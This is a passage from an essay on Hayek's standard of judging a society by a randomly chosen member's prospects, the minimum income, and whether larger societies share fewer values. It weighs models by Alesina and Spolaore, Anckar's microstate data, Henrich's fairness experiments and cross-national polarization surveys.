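Now suppose that a new rule cuts the worshippers' chance to 10% and raises everyone else's to 85%. The random member's chance goes up, to 77.5%. Hayek would surely have disliked this result, and he sometimes wrote that policy should increase everyone's chances *equally*. But that is a different aim from making the random member's chances as great as possible, and he never said which should give way when they conflict. (He also doubted that anyone could put numbers on such chances.)

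Choosing between whole societies raises a similar problem. Hayek said that the best society is the one in which we would prefer to place our children if we knew that a lottery would decide their position. Someone sure of being an aristocrat might like a country of great estates, but he thought someone more likely to end up as a farm labourer would choose an industrial society with better prospects for the great majority. Here are two invented societies of 100 people, and a version of the industrial one with a minimum income. Raising its ten poorest members from 15 to 25 costs the other ninety a little over 1 each in taxes, and we suppose that weaker incentives cost them almost 2 more.

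| | Estates | Industry | Industry with a minimum income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes | 5 people have 1,000, 95 have 20 | 90 people have 50, 10 have 15 | 90 people have 47, 10 have 25 |
| Average | 69 | 46.5 | 44.8 |
| Person in the middle | 20 | 50 | 47 |
| Worst-off person | 20 | 15 | 25 |

The estates have the highest average income, industry gives the person in the middle the most, and industry with a minimum income gives the worst off the most. To say which society gives a random child the best chances, we have to decide how to weigh a small risk of poverty against a likely gain, and how much an extra 10 benefits someone who already has 1,000. The economist John Harsanyi had argued that someone making this choice should pick the society with the highest average welfare, which need not be the one with the highest average income. Hayek's remark about the great majority suggests that he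 was thinking of the person in the middle.

Hayek first thought seriously about the problem in the summer of 1940, when he was living in London and thought German bombing might kill him. People in several neutral countries had offered to take in his small children, so he had to compare the United States, Argentina and Sweden as places where chance would largely determine their lives. For himself, with an established career and reputation, he might have preferred a European country. For them he preferred the United States, because it lacked Europe's sharp social distinctions. He added that he had assumed a white family would take them. A father making arrangements could reasonably assume this, but the assumption doesn't belong in a test of the American social order, since a member picked at random might have been black. Properly applied, the standard would have required Hayek to count the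 prospects of black Americans in 1940, and the United States would have fared badly by it.

The standard has the advantage that people can use it to criticise a whole society. It is also arguably a concept of social value that needs no shared ends. It covers everyone in a society and ranks some arrangements above others, and people can apply it without agreeing about the shrine. It can apply to a village or a nation. It even provides some basis for valuing midwives, because people who die in childbirth can't pursue any further purposes, whatever those might have been. It provides much less basis for valuing the storyteller, who serves the purposes of only some people.

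Hayek would have objected that he meant the test of a random member's prospects for judging general rules, not for pricing a service. But he also said that economists may judge "all particular institutions" by whether they help to maintain the market order, which he valued because it improves everyone's chances. A national midwifery service is an institution, so we can ask whether it improves a random member's prospects.

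People need some shared values to live by the standard. They have to accept that a stranger's purposes count as much as their own, and keep accepting it when the rules turn out badly for them. But the comparison of prospects does not depend on those values. A child picked at random can have better prospects in one country than in another even if most people in both countries think that only their own clan counts.

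### The minimum income

Although Hayek opposed social justice, he thought the government of a free society could assure everyone a minimum income, provided that it did so outside the market and did not fix wages. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Adam Tebble argues that Hayek's rejection of social justice leaves no room for this concession, which he calls a "fatal ambivalence", while Vikash Yadav takes the opposite view.

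Whether the minimum implies a common scale of ends depends largely on the reason for it, and Hayek offered more than one. One is that the whole community may have a moral duty to help those who cannot help themselves. In that case, the government taxes people who would rather spend the money on a pilgrimage or a yacht, on the grounds that relieving hunger matters more. Everybody then has to serve a ranking of ends, though a short one.

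Alternatively, the minimum might be an insurance policy that is in everyone's interest. This seems to need no common ranking, since each person judges whether the cover is worth the premium. But a healthy heir has no use for it, and someone born with a severe disability never had the chance to buy it. To say that it is in *everyone's* interest, Hayek would have to imagine people choosing before they know their circumstances, which brings back the random member. He also argued that people who leave the security of a small group and become helpless will react violently. That may be a good reason to pay them, though it treats their hunger as a threat to public order.

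None of these reasons determines how large the minimum income should be. Hayek said that it would depend on a country's average wealth, but someone still has to decide when another pound for the poorest is worth what it costs everybody else. So his support for a minimum income presupposes a judgement of social value, at least about basic needs. He could still consistently refuse to rank the jobs of a nurse and a butcher, because a minimum income doesn't depend on how much each is worth to society.

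In *Hayek, Buchanan and the justification of the market*, Sugden (2024) reads Hayek as offering a kind of social contract. Everyone accepts the rules of the market because the rules improve everyone's chances, and having accepted them, nobody may complain about an undeserved loss. Hayek said that he had no basic quarrel with the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. But Sugden argues that people who agreed to the market on those terms would want protection against its worst results as well as a chance at its best ones. The protection would have to be partial, because full compensation would destroy the incentives that make the market productive. But it would be part of the agreement, so people who fell on hard times would have a valid claim to it. Hayek denied this, writing that nobody can have a moral claim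 to something that exists only because other people risked their resources to create it.

Sugden has the stronger argument here, provided that Hayek meant what he said about choosing a society by lot. The investor took the risk under rules of property and contract, which Hayek himself justifies by their effect on everyone's prospects. If rules that included a levy for the unlucky would improve those prospects more, the investor was never entitled to the whole return. Hayek could reply that the levy would grow at every election until it stifled the market. That prediction about politics may be a good one, but it doesn't refute the claim.

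### Whether results can be better or worse

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several other critics who object to Hayek's unwillingness to judge what markets and customs produce. Amartya Sen argues that market outcomes can be unjust even under ideal conditions, and that Hayek underrates what public institutions do to develop people's capabilities. Philip Pettit, who understands freedom as not being at another's mercy, thinks that spontaneous order can leave workers dominated by the wealthy. Daniel Luban points out that an undesigned order may be neither just nor desirable. Caste systems and slavery arose partly spontaneously. According to the encyclopedia, Hayek would have admitted this, and he condemned slavery.

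The encyclopedia defends Hayek on the ground that he separated what is bad from what is unjust. A child born with a cleft palate has suffered a misfortune, but no one has wronged the child. People should repair the palate because it is bad to have, and they don't need a theory of fair distribution to know that. This has some force as a defence of his views on justice. But it also implies that a society in which surgeons repair cleft palates is better, in that respect, than one in which they don't. Hayek can hold that this difference has nothing to do with justice, but it is hard to see how he could also deny that it is a difference in how well the two societies are doing.

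The economist James Buchanan avoided this difficulty by claiming less for the market. He agreed with Hayek that a society has no single objective for economists to maximise. But as Sugden explains, Hayek still presented the price system as the solution to *society's* economic problem of making the best use of knowledge scattered among millions of people. Buchanan distrusted that way of talking. He held that a market is simply people's voluntary exchanges, and is not a means to anything. He was interested in the wealth of nations only as a welcome by-product of freedom. Someone who takes this view can do almost entirely without social value, but can't recommend markets on the ground that they make society as a whole better off. Hayek recommended them partly on that ground, so he needed a standard for judging when a society as a whole is better off.

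## Why larger communities might share fewer values

Hayek expected that the larger a society became, the fewer particular facts and interests all its members would have in common. Taken literally, this is almost bound to be true, because a newcomer may shorten the list of things that every member accepts but can never lengthen it. But shared values are the ones that *most* members hold, and a newcomer who agrees with the majority makes it larger. If growth reduces this kind of agreement, it must have some effect besides adding people. Writers since the eighteenth century have suggested several effects it might have, and not all of them thought that less agreement was a bad thing.

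### What follows from numbers alone

Suppose each person has a 99% chance of believing that hospitality is a duty, and nobody's opinion affects anybody else's. The chance that all 150 people in a village believe it is 0.99^150, or about 22%. For a town of 1,000 it is about 1 in 23,000, and for a nation of 50 million it is practically zero, since about half a million people there don't believe it. Yet the share of people who do is about 99% in all three places.

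Now suppose 70% of people want to keep the shrine, 20% want to close it and 10% want to turn it into a library. Two people picked at random agree with probability 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54, so they differ 46% of the time. Anckar (1999), in *Homogeneity and Smallness*, traces this measure to the political scientist Douglas Rae, who used it for the chance that two random voters support different parties. The size of the community barely affects the chance that two people differ. In a village of 150 it is 46.3%, because we can't pick the same villager twice.

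A larger population does add rare views. Imagine a hundred unusual creeds, each with one adherent in every 10,000 people. The village will have one or two people who follow any of them, while the nation will have 5,000 followers of each. The nation has far more creeds, but the chance that two random people differ is about 2% in both places. Unlike a lone villager, 5,000 followers can rent a hall and publish a magazine, so their creed is more likely to survive and other people are more likely to hear of it. A large society can therefore easily look more divided than it is.

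Small communities also differ from one another by chance, so some will be unusually united. If 10% of a country's people want to close the shrine, we should expect the share to be 5% in some villages and 15% in others, even if people had settled in them at random.

All these sums assume that people form their opinions independently. Neighbours don't, and most of the proposed explanations concern how they influence one another.

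### Enforcing a single code

The political scientists Robert Dahl and Edward Tufte, in *Size and Democracy* (1973), expected people in small communities to be more alike in their beliefs, values and goals than people in large ones. Anckar quotes their reasons. In a small community, more people follow a single code of conduct, and others learn it easily by listening and watching. Everyone notices a breach. Neighbours can punish the offender in many ways, some of them subtle, and the punishment is hard to escape.

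If a villager stops praying at the shrine, everyone might know within two weeks, and the village's only baker might become curt with her. In a city, she could buy her bread from someone who doesn't know whether she prays.

This explanation depends on people knowing one another. Everyone in a village of 150 can know everyone else, which is impossible in a population of 50 million. But a large population can still live in small groups, as the Hutterites do. About 400 of them settled in colonies in North America in the 1870s, and they now number some 50,000. Because their colonies stay small, each member still lives among people who would notice a lapse.

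Enforcement in small groups also doesn't guarantee agreement across a nation. Dahl and Tufte's mechanism explains why a village might be uniform, but not why different villages should have the same code. If each village enforces its own code, strict enforcement keeps the villages different. When enforcement weakens, and young people start to marry and work elsewhere, villagers may disagree more with their neighbours and less with the rest of the country.

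Neighbours can see and punish only conduct. Someone who goes to the shrine to avoid gossip may not value the shrine at all, so a village can share fewer values than its habits suggest.

Large states have other means of spreading a code. In 1794 the priest and revolutionary Henri Grégoire reported that at least six million people in France, out of fewer than thirty million, knew no French. The population has more than doubled since then, yet schools, conscription and broadcasting have spread French to nearly everyone. The schools that taught the language also taught a common set of values, though sharing a language doesn't in itself mean sharing values.

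### Interests and a share in the whole

Montesquieu wrote in 1748 that a large republic sacrifices the common good to a thousand considerations, while citizens of a small one feel it more strongly and know it better. Spolaore (2012) quotes this in *The Economics of Political Borders*, along with a remark by the Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria. Beccaria thought that as a society grows, each member becomes a smaller part of the whole, and public spirit shrinks in proportion unless the laws reinforce it.

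Beccaria's point is about numbers. If one villager fails to help mend the bridge, it may collapse, but one tax evader makes no visible difference to a nation's bridges. People in a large society therefore have less reason to act on a value, though they may still hold it. Tax evaders, for example, often disapprove of tax evasion.

Opponents of the proposed American constitution called a republic so large and diverse an absurdity. James Madison agreed that a large republic would contain more variety, but argued in the tenth *Federalist* paper (1787) that this was an advantage. He reasoned that a small society would probably have few distinct parties and interests, so one of them could easily form a majority and oppress everyone else. In a large society, a majority with a common motive for injustice was less likely to exist, and if it did, its members would have more trouble discovering their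 own strength and acting together. Madison thought a craze for paper money or for cancelling debts, for example, was less likely to spread through the whole Union than through a single state.

Madison's point about the difficulty of acting together has no bearing on shared values, because people who have trouble acting together may still agree. His point about the variety of interests has less bearing than it seems to. A debtor and a creditor can have the same ideas about thrift, family and honest dealing and still fight over a law that cancels debts. People can even come into conflict because they want the same thing, as Francis I of France and the Emperor Charles V did over Milan. Conflicting interests may in time lead people to adopt different values, as when debtors come to think lending at interest is wicked, but Madison's argument does not depend on this.

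### The division of labour

In *The Division of Labour in Society* (1893), the French sociologist Émile Durkheim gave a fuller account of how growth might change people's beliefs. When more people live in close contact, more of them compete for the same livelihoods. They can avoid some of this competition by specialising. A soldier seeks glory and a priest seeks moral authority, so both can succeed in the same town. But people who do different work have different experiences, and any beliefs they all share have to suit all of them.

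Durkheim thought this made common beliefs fewer and more abstract. A group whose members all live in much the same way can revere a particular animal or tree, but people spread across many regions and trades can agree only on more general principles, which leave each person more to work out alone. In an 1898 essay, written while France was divided over the wrongful treason conviction of Alfred Dreyfus, a Jewish army officer, Durkheim predicted that members of a large and varied society would eventually have nothing in common except their humanity. The human person would then be the only thing they could all hold sacred.

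If Durkheim was right, a large society stops agreeing about the shrine but still has a reason to value the midwife. Its few remaining shared values could have as many adherents as the old ones had, and he believed that respect for the individual was growing stronger. But agreeing on an abstract value leaves many particular cases unsettled. Two doctors may both respect the human person and still disagree about whether to let a patient refuse a blood transfusion and die.

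Durkheim did not think a large population was enough to produce division of labour. He observed that China and Russia had far more people than the most advanced countries of Europe but much less division of labour. He thought this was because their people lived in separate groups with little contact. He also didn't expect a society to fall apart when its members became less alike, because specialists such as a baker and a midwife need one another whether or not they share a religion.

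Specialisation can even unite a community if all its members specialise in the same thing. Anckar quotes an observer who found that nobody on the Caribbean island of Dominica, from small farmers to housewives, was indifferent to the future of the banana trade. Small economies often depend on one product in this way. The islanders share an interest rather than a value, but it gives them a common subject and a reason to want the same policies.

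### Taking in people who already differ

A village of 150 can become a community of 1,500 through births or by merging with its neighbours, and how widely its values are shared can depend on which. In seven of ten such villages, everybody might pray at one shrine, in two everybody might pray at another, and in the last nobody might pray. If the ten villages merge, two randomly chosen members will differ on this 46% of the time. If one village instead grows tenfold through births, and all the children follow their parents' practice, its members will still all agree.

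Nobody changed their mind when the villages merged. People along the valley had disagreed just as much before, but the disagreement was between communities rather than within one. Much of the variety Madison described also came from joining communities that already differed. When he urged Americans to "extend the sphere", he was proposing to join thirteen existing states, some with slave plantations and others with merchant ports.

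Spolaore argues that a country that adds regions unlike itself will tend to become more diverse. The differences need not last. In the Low Countries, the division between Protestants and Catholics once helped decide the borders, but the division between Dutch and French speakers later became more important. Governments also try to remove differences. According to Spolaore, Ottoman rulers could tolerate very diverse minorities because they did not depend much on their subjects' approval, whereas the smaller and more democratic states of the past two centuries often tried to make their citizens alike through education and propaganda.

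### A model of size and disagreement

*On the Number and Size of Nations* (Alesina and Spolaore, 1997) treats the size of countries as a trade-off. A larger country can spread the cost of government over more taxpayers, but its population is more diverse, so its government suits the average citizen less well.

The economists represent the world as a line. An example with invented figures is a coast 1,000 kilometres long, with a million people spread evenly along it. Every country needs one government, which costs £100 million a year however many people it serves, so each extra country adds £100 to the average person's annual taxes. A government right next to where someone lives is worth £10,000 a year to that person, and its value falls by £10 for every kilometre it is further away.

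The best arrangement has countries of equal length, each with its government in the middle. If there are *N* countries, each covers 1/*N* of the coast. Its citizens live anywhere from right beside the government to half a country away, so their average distance from it is a quarter of the country's length, or 1/(4*N*) of the coast. Let *g* be the value of a government on the doorstep (£10,000), *a* the fraction of that value that a person would lose at a distance of the whole coast (here 1, meaning all of it), and *k* the cost of one government divided by the population of the whole coast (£100). The average person then bears a cost of

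*kN* + *ga*/(4*N*).

One more country adds *k* to the taxes and reduces the loss from distance by roughly *ga*/(4*N*²). The total is lowest when these amounts are equal, which gives

*N* = √(*ga*/4*k*).

For the coast, *N* = √(10,000/400) = 5.

| Number of countries | Tax per person | Average loss from distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £100 | £2,500 | £2,600 |
| 4 | £400 | £625 | £1,025 |
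| 5 | £500 | £500 | £1,000 |
| 6 | £600 | £417 | £1,017 |
| 10 | £1,000 | £250 | £1,250 |

Disagreements matter here when they concern things that citizens have to share. Spolaore points out that a society may be better off if some people like turkey sandwiches and others like chicken, since each can eat what they prefer. A nation can likewise have many storytellers, since nobody has to listen to all of them, but it has only one law on whether shrines may stay open. In a review for the Independent Institute, the economist David Friedman adds that a public service, such as the enforcement of religious conformity, can have negative value for some citizens.

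Actual borders need not follow the formula. Alesina and Spolaore (2000), in *Conflict, Defense Spending and the Number of Nations*, work out what happens if majorities in the affected countries decide whether to create or abolish a country. Without any threat of war, voters on the coast would settle on about √(*ga*/2*k*) countries, which is seven instead of five. They create too many because people near a border pay the same taxes as people in the capital and get less for them. Dictators create too few. By a formula in Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg (2004), in *Trade, Growth and the Size of Countries*, there would be two countries if rulers divided the coast to suit themselves and each had to keep only 8% of his subjects content. So the size of a country depends partly on who drew its borders, as well as on how much its people agree.

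Large countries need not be more divided than small ones, even if every country would become more divided by expanding. Spolaore compares countries to houses before central heating. People in cold climates built small houses because large ones were hard to heat. Those small houses might still have been colder than large houses in warm places, though larger houses in the same cold climate would have been even colder. Similarly, people in a region with deep divisions may have formed small states that were still more divided than large states elsewhere.

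### Whether neighbours want the same things

In the coast model, the link between size and disagreement is an assumption. Alesina and Spolaore state explicitly in their 2000 paper that people who live far apart also differ widely in their preferences. The 2004 paper calls this "extreme" in a footnote, but explains that it lets the economists work with a single dimension. Friedman called the line "wildly unrealistic but very useful".

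Suppose that people care only about their government's policies, not about how far away it is. Opinions run along a scale from 0 to 1,000, each point of disagreement costs £10, and every village on the coast contains the whole range of opinion in equal proportions. A government in the middle of the scale is then 250 points from its citizens on average, whether it rules the whole coast or a single village, so the average person loses £2,500 however many countries there are. Five countries would cost the average person £3,000 in total, compared with £2,600 for one. The best number of countries is therefore one, and opinion in that country is no more divided than in any of its villages.

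Etro (2003), in *Globalization and Political Geography*, says that the original result holds in some form as long as geographical distance is correlated with differences in preferences. He thinks European experience supports this, since regions far from the capital are the most likely to want something different. That is plausible for Catalonia or Scotland, but less so for disputes between young and old, or between believers and atheists, who often live in the same street.

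In *Equilibrium National Border and Its Stability* (Berg and Kim 2016), a person's place on the line represents only their preferences, and each person chooses between two countries. Public services improve as a country gains taxpayers, so a country that gets slightly ahead attracts people at the border, and others may follow them. This happens more easily when people are more alike, because they have less reason to dislike the other country's policies. In that case, agreement makes a country large, rather than size causing disagreement.

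The coast can also become more crowded without becoming longer. If four million people live on it instead of one million, each government costs £25 per head of the whole population, and the best number of countries rises to √(10,000/100) = 10. Each country now has 400,000 people instead of 200,000, but covers half as much coast, so its average citizen is 25 kilometres from the government instead of 50. Disagreement halves even though each country's population doubles, because disagreement in the model depends on how much coast a country covers, not on how many people live there.

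### Which of these are effects of size

In a larger community, unanimity is less likely, more people hold any given rare view, and each person has a smaller share in the whole. Size alone does not change how often two randomly chosen members disagree. Weak enforcement, specialisation and the mixing of different groups can change it, but a large community may lack any of these and a small one may have them.

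| Possible cause of disagreement | Large population with little of it | Small population with much of it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak face-to-face enforcement | The Hutterites, in their separate colonies | A hamlet of holiday homes whose owners rarely meet |
| Specialisation | Russia in Durkheim's time, where most people were peasants | A polar research station |
| Mixing of groups that already differ | Japan, which grew from about 35 million people in 1872 to over 120 million, mostly through births | Antelope, after Rajneesh's followers arrived |

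Still, size makes all three more likely. A village can't keep an eye surgeon busy full-time, strangers can't enforce a code by gossip, and a state that expands far enough will reach people with other customs. So it is reasonable to expect large societies to share fewer detailed rules about how to live, though the strength of this tendency has to be measured. Agreement should also depend on how a society became large. An empire that grew by conquest should have less of it than an equally populous nation that grew by births, unless schools or force have since made the empire's people more alike.

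## What measurements show about size and agreement

To test whether larger societies share fewer values, researchers need measures of both size and agreement. They can look up populations, but agreement is harder to measure. Dahl and Tufte distinguished categoric diversity (differences in group membership, such as ethnicity, language or religion) from attitudinal diversity (differences in opinions and aims). Their explanation of why small communities are uniform concerned attitudes, but they had data only on group membership.

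### Ethnic and religious groups

Anckar tested their hypothesis on the 43 independent states that had fewer than a million people in the 1990s. Of these, 29 are island states, which should have favoured the hypothesis because he expected isolation to draw people together. He compared these microstates with four groups of larger states: 28 with about 3 to 5 million people, 17 with 9 to 11 million, 21 with 20 to 44 million, and 12 with more than 75 million. He measured diversity with one index for ethnicity and language and another for religion. Both use Rae's formula for the chance that two randomly chosen people differ, so scores run from 0 to nearly 1.

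Larger states were slightly more diverse on average, but the tendency was weak and inconsistent. States of the same size differed far more from one another, as some of the ethnic scores show:

| | Low ethnic diversity | High ethnic diversity |
|---|---|---|
| **Under 1 million people** | Tonga (0.02), Iceland (0.08) | Micronesia (0.75), Djibouti (0.81) |
| **Over 20 million people** | North Korea (0.00), Bangladesh (0.05) | Indonesia (0.80), Kenya (0.90) |

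The religious scores were just as mixed. Malta scored 0.05 and Vanuatu 0.82, while among large countries Pakistan scored 0.06 and Nigeria 0.70. A few of these scores are hard to believe. Cyprus scored 0.76. Under Rae's formula, two random people can differ that often only if every group has less than half of the population, but roughly three-quarters of Cypriots were Greek Orthodox. Errors like this could hide a relationship between size and religious diversity, though the ethnic scores, which look more plausible, don't show much of one either.

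The political scientists John Gerring and Wouter Veenendaal came to a different conclusion in *Cohesion* (2020), a chapter of their book *Population and Politics*. They regressed several measures of ethnic and linguistic diversity on population (fitting the line that best predicts diversity from size) and found a strong relationship. Size was also strongly related to how closely people are connected. The evidence on deviance was less clear. Larger communities seem to have more of it, but Gerring and Veenendaal argue that what counts as deviant depends on perception.

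Differences in method could explain why they disagree with Anckar about ethnic diversity. Averages for a few groups of states can easily miss a modest effect. If scores within each size group typically lie about 0.28 from the group's average, chance alone could put the average of 12 giant states about 0.09 above or below that of 41 microstates (two of the 43 lacked data), so a real difference of 0.1 might well go unnoticed. Anckar also left out states that fell between his groups, such as those with 12 million or 60 million people. A regression can use every country, and might detect a slope that the group averages don't show. Such a relationship could be strong in the sense that it is very unlikely to be a coincidence, even if we could predict little about a country's diversity from its size.

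The choice of measure also matters. If a researcher counts languages instead of using Rae's formula, the result will tend to rise with population, as the number of rare creeds does. Cut-offs can have the opposite effect. Some lists of ethnic groups leave out any group with less than 1% of a country's people. In Indonesia in the 1990s, that rule could have left out a people of nearly two million, while in Tonga it could have left out only groups of about a thousand or fewer.

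Many small states are diverse for reasons unrelated to their size. Guyana, Fiji and Suriname have mixed populations largely because colonial rulers and planters brought in labourers from India and elsewhere, and Qatar does because it employs so many foreigners. A regression that compares only countries with similar histories may therefore show an effect of size that does not appear in the raw averages.

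Ethnicity is a poor guide to people's values. *Culture, Ethnicity, and Diversity* (Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg, 2017) compared survey answers in 76 countries and found that ethnicity helped to predict values, but that values varied more within ethnic groups than between them. Ethnically diverse countries were also no more culturally diverse than others. So even if populous countries have more ethnic groups, their people may agree about as much as people in small countries do.

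### Counting political parties

Anckar measured attitudes by counting political parties. He reasoned that the more parties a country has, the more people dissent from the majority's view. He dropped eight microstates that banned or restricted parties, including Brunei and Vatican City, and compared the other 35 with 20 medium-sized and 21 large democracies. The microstates averaged about 6 parties and the large states about 27, with the medium-sized states in between.

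Voting rules don't explain why microstates have fewer parties than large states. Proportional representation usually helps small parties, but microstates that used it or a mixed system still averaged only 8.1 parties, compared with 5.1 in those with plurality or majority voting. The averages for large states were 26.2 and 27.0 respectively. Among the microstates, those with smaller populations also had fewer parties, but they were not less ethnically diverse. Anckar concluded that ethnic and religious differences are less likely to become differences of opinion in a small country. He thought that islanders in particular know one another and realize they have to get along. Among states with fewer than half a million people, the 24 island states averaged 4.1 parties and the eight mainland states averaged 7.3.

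This is Anckar's best evidence that small societies agree more, but a party count is a poor measure of values, partly because a party, like a rare creed, needs enough followers to survive. Suppose a party needs 500 members, and one person in 1,000 would join a party to bring back the monarchy. The cause would have 20,000 supporters in a state of 20 million but only 100 in a state of 100,000, so only the larger state would have a monarchist party, although the view is equally common in both.

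Anckar deliberately gave tiny parties the same weight as large ones, because they too show that somebody dissents. His count of parties therefore measures how many views have organised supporters, rather than how often people disagree. If a country has two parties with half of the vote each, two random voters support different parties 50% of the time. If another country has 25 parties, one with 76% of the vote and the rest with 1% each, two random voters differ only 42% of the time. Anckar had used Rae's formula to avoid this problem with ethnic groups, and could have used it for parties too if he had collected their vote shares.

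People may also disagree without forming parties. Tuvalu has none, but its parliament has voted prime ministers out of office more than once. Van der Vlist, in *From personalistic to programmatic*, studied election campaigns in eight municipalities in Italy, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland, and conducted 117 interviews. Candidates in the smaller places competed as individuals rather than over programmes, while those in the larger ones had distinct agendas and took different positions. Van der Vlist attributes this to social relations, which can make it easier or harder for conflict over programmes to develop. So villagers who disagree about the shrine might still vote for a cousin or a trusted neighbour, and an outsider who looked only at the election would not learn that they disagree.

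Some microstates had many parties. The Comoros had 19, Equatorial Guinea 18, and Fiji, Guyana and Suriname 16 each, while Nauru and the Marshall Islands had one. Some of the parties in the Comoros may have been little more than a politician and his friends. Low counts can also mislead, because a single party can contain several factions that want different things.

### Dividing money with strangers

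Experiments let researchers observe what people do rather than how they organise. Henrich and colleagues (2010), in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, had 2,148 people in 15 populations play games with real money. The players included Hadza foragers in Tanzania, Samburu herders in Kenya, villagers in Fiji and wage workers in rural Missouri. The stake in each game was about one day's local wage, and nobody knew who the other players were.

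- In the Dictator Game, one player divides the money and the other takes what he or she gets.
- In the Ultimatum Game, the second player decides in advance which offers to refuse. If the actual offer is one of those, neither player gets anything.
- In the Third-Party Punishment Game, an onlooker receives half as much money as the other two have to divide, and can spend a fifth of it to fine the divider three times that amount.

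Suppose the stake in the third game is $100, and the divider keeps $90 and gives $10. The onlooker goes home with $50 by doing nothing, but can pay $10 of it to punish the divider, who then loses $30 and ends up with $60. Someone who cared only about money would never pay to punish, or refuse an offer above zero in the Ultimatum Game.

The researchers measured how far a community depended on markets by the share of its calories that it bought instead of growing, hunting or fishing. Among people of similar age, income and so on, offers rose by about 2 to 3.4% of the stake for every extra 20 percentage points of bought food. Going from no bought food to only bought food therefore adds about 17% of the stake to offers in the Dictator Game, where populations' average offers ranged from 26% to 47%. People who belonged to a world religion also tended to offer more, but this result disappeared when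 the researchers allowed for differences between continents.

Across communities of 20 to 4,600 members, size had no clear effect on offers but a large effect on punishment. According to the researchers' statistical model, people in a community of 50 would most often accept any offer, however low, while those in a community of 5,000 would most often punish anything less than an equal split. Larger communities did not always buy more of their food. In Kenya, Orma herders bought 72% of their calories and lived in communities of about 125, while Gusii farmers bought only 28% and lived in communities of about 4,000.

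Henrich and colleagues had expected larger communities to punish more. In a small group, someone who acts unfairly gets a bad reputation and may receive no help later. As the group grows, people lose track of one another's reputations, so ordinary members have to be willing to punish offenders even at a loss to themselves. This complicates Dahl and Tufte's idea that small communities are better at enforcing a code, because punishment by strangers can partly replace gossip, which may weaken as a community grows.

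The results held up in a limited replication, the team's second round of experiments, which returned to five of the earlier populations and added ten new ones. People who depended more on markets again made higher Ultimatum Game offers. The Au of New Guinea again made fairly high offers although they bought almost no food, as did a second New Guinea population that the team added to check this odd result. Dependence on markets accounted for 52% of the variation between the populations' average Dictator Game offers, but all the measured characteristics combined accounted for only 8 to 14% of the variation in individuals' offers.

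The link between community size and punishment also has more than one possible explanation. Henrich and colleagues cite ethnographic evidence that communities without effective ways to punish offenders split up when they reach about 300 people. If so, willingness to punish may allow a community to grow large, rather than growth making its members more willing to punish. The large villages in the experiment would then be the ones that had stayed together.

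Above all, the games measure how people treat strangers, not what they think is worth having. A woman who refuses a tenth of a day's wage shows that she will pay to enforce fair division, but we don't learn whether she would spend the money on a pilgrimage or a radio. The researchers also compared averages, which don't measure agreement. If everyone in one village offers 40%, while half of another village offers 30% and the other half 50%, both villages average 40%, but only the people in the first village agree.

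The results on punishment suggest that agreement need not decline steadily with size. People's thresholds clustered at two extremes, with some accepting anything and others insisting on half. If most people in a tiny community are at one extreme and most people in a community of 5,000 are at the other, the two groups must be about equal at some size in between, so a medium-sized community would be the most divided on this norm.

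### How far apart people's survey answers are

Surveys come closer to values because they ask people what they approve of. Young, Ackland and colleagues (2026), in *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering*, used answers from 364,142 people in 105 countries between 1999 and 2022. There were 14 questions. Some asked whether things such as divorce, abortion, euthanasia or taking bribes can be justified, and others were about incomes, state ownership, democracy and army rule. For each country, an algorithm sorted people into two clusters, so that members of the same cluster gave answers as similar as possible. The researchers then calculated three things:

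- *Separation* is the distance between the two clusters' average answers, from 0 for identical answers to 1 for opposite ends of every scale.
- *Dispersion* is how far people typically are from the average of their own cluster, on the same scale.
- *Equality of size* is 1 if each cluster has half of the people, and approaches 0 as one of them takes in almost everybody.

Average separation was 0.18, or about 1.6 steps on a question with ten possible answers. Average dispersion was 0.20, or about 1.8 steps, so people were typically a little further from their own cluster's average than the two clusters' averages were from each other. Average equality of size was 0.88, or a split of about 70% to 30%. The algorithm always finds two clusters, even in a country where most people are in the middle, so these figures don't mean that every country has two hostile camps.

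The clusters differed most over cultural questions, such as abortion and homosexuality, and less over the economy or how to govern. In the United States, where the researchers used a different survey, people were also far apart on health insurance and on whether black Americans face unfair obstacles. These disputes are at least partly about ends, like the dispute about the shrine. But because the researchers chose questions relevant to politics, their surveys can show how divided a country is over contested matters and will miss many of the things on which nearly everyone agrees, such as that mothers should survive childbirth.

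Young and colleagues also used 114 surveys from 57 countries to look for characteristics of countries that go with division. In ethnically diverse countries, the clusters were further apart, there was more disagreement within each cluster, and one cluster was more likely to dominate. The dominance of one cluster may help reconcile this result with that of Desmet and colleagues, who found no link between ethnic and cultural diversity. Two random people belong to different clusters half of the time if the two clusters are equal in size, but only 32% of the time if the split is 80% to 20%. The clusters in an ethnically diverse country can therefore be further apart without people disagreeing more often.

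Economic and social development mattered more for how evenly a country was split. The United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, accounted for 41% of the variation in evenness. Less developed countries typically had a large conservative majority and a small liberal minority, while in more developed countries the two groups were closer in size. A comparison of a poor village society with a rich nation would therefore probably find more agreement in the village, even if population size had no effect.

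### The missing comparison

A direct test would ask people in many countries the same questions about values, measure how much their answers vary within each country, and compare that variation with population. Such tests are hard to find. Young and colleagues tried 14 possible predictors of division, including inflation, internet use and the number of parties, but not population. In *Value consensus and importance: a cross-national study*, Schwartz and Sagie (2000) devised an index of how far people in a country agree about ten types of values. They applied it to 7,856 teachers in 42 nations to study the effects of development and democracy. Teachers are likely to be more alike than a whole population, since they have similar educations and jobs.

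Even if populous countries are more ethnically diverse, as *Cohesion* suggests, and ethnically diverse countries have clusters that are further apart, populous countries don't necessarily have clusters that are further apart. Ethnic diversity accounts for 21% of the variation in separation. Unless population accounted for more than 79% of the variation in ethnic diversity, larger countries could still have clusters that were no further apart, or were even closer together. Population can't account for nearly that much, since Bangladesh scores 0.05 for ethnic diversity and Micronesia 0.75. If it accounted for 10%, and affected separation only through ethnic diversity, it would account for about 2% of the variation in separation, which would be of little use for predicting whether a particular country is divided.

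A proper test would have to include small countries, which researchers tend to neglect. *Scaling the Political World* (2020), the opening chapter of Gerring and Veenendaal's book, warns that scholars concentrate on large communities and so rely on highly unrepresentative samples. A survey that leaves out microstates can compare Denmark with India but not with Tuvalu. Nations may also be too large to show Dahl and Tufte's effect, which they thought might apply only to places smaller than most towns. Anckar replied that some of his microstates were smaller than an average town, but even Tuvalu has about 10,000 people, far too many for everyone to know everyone else.

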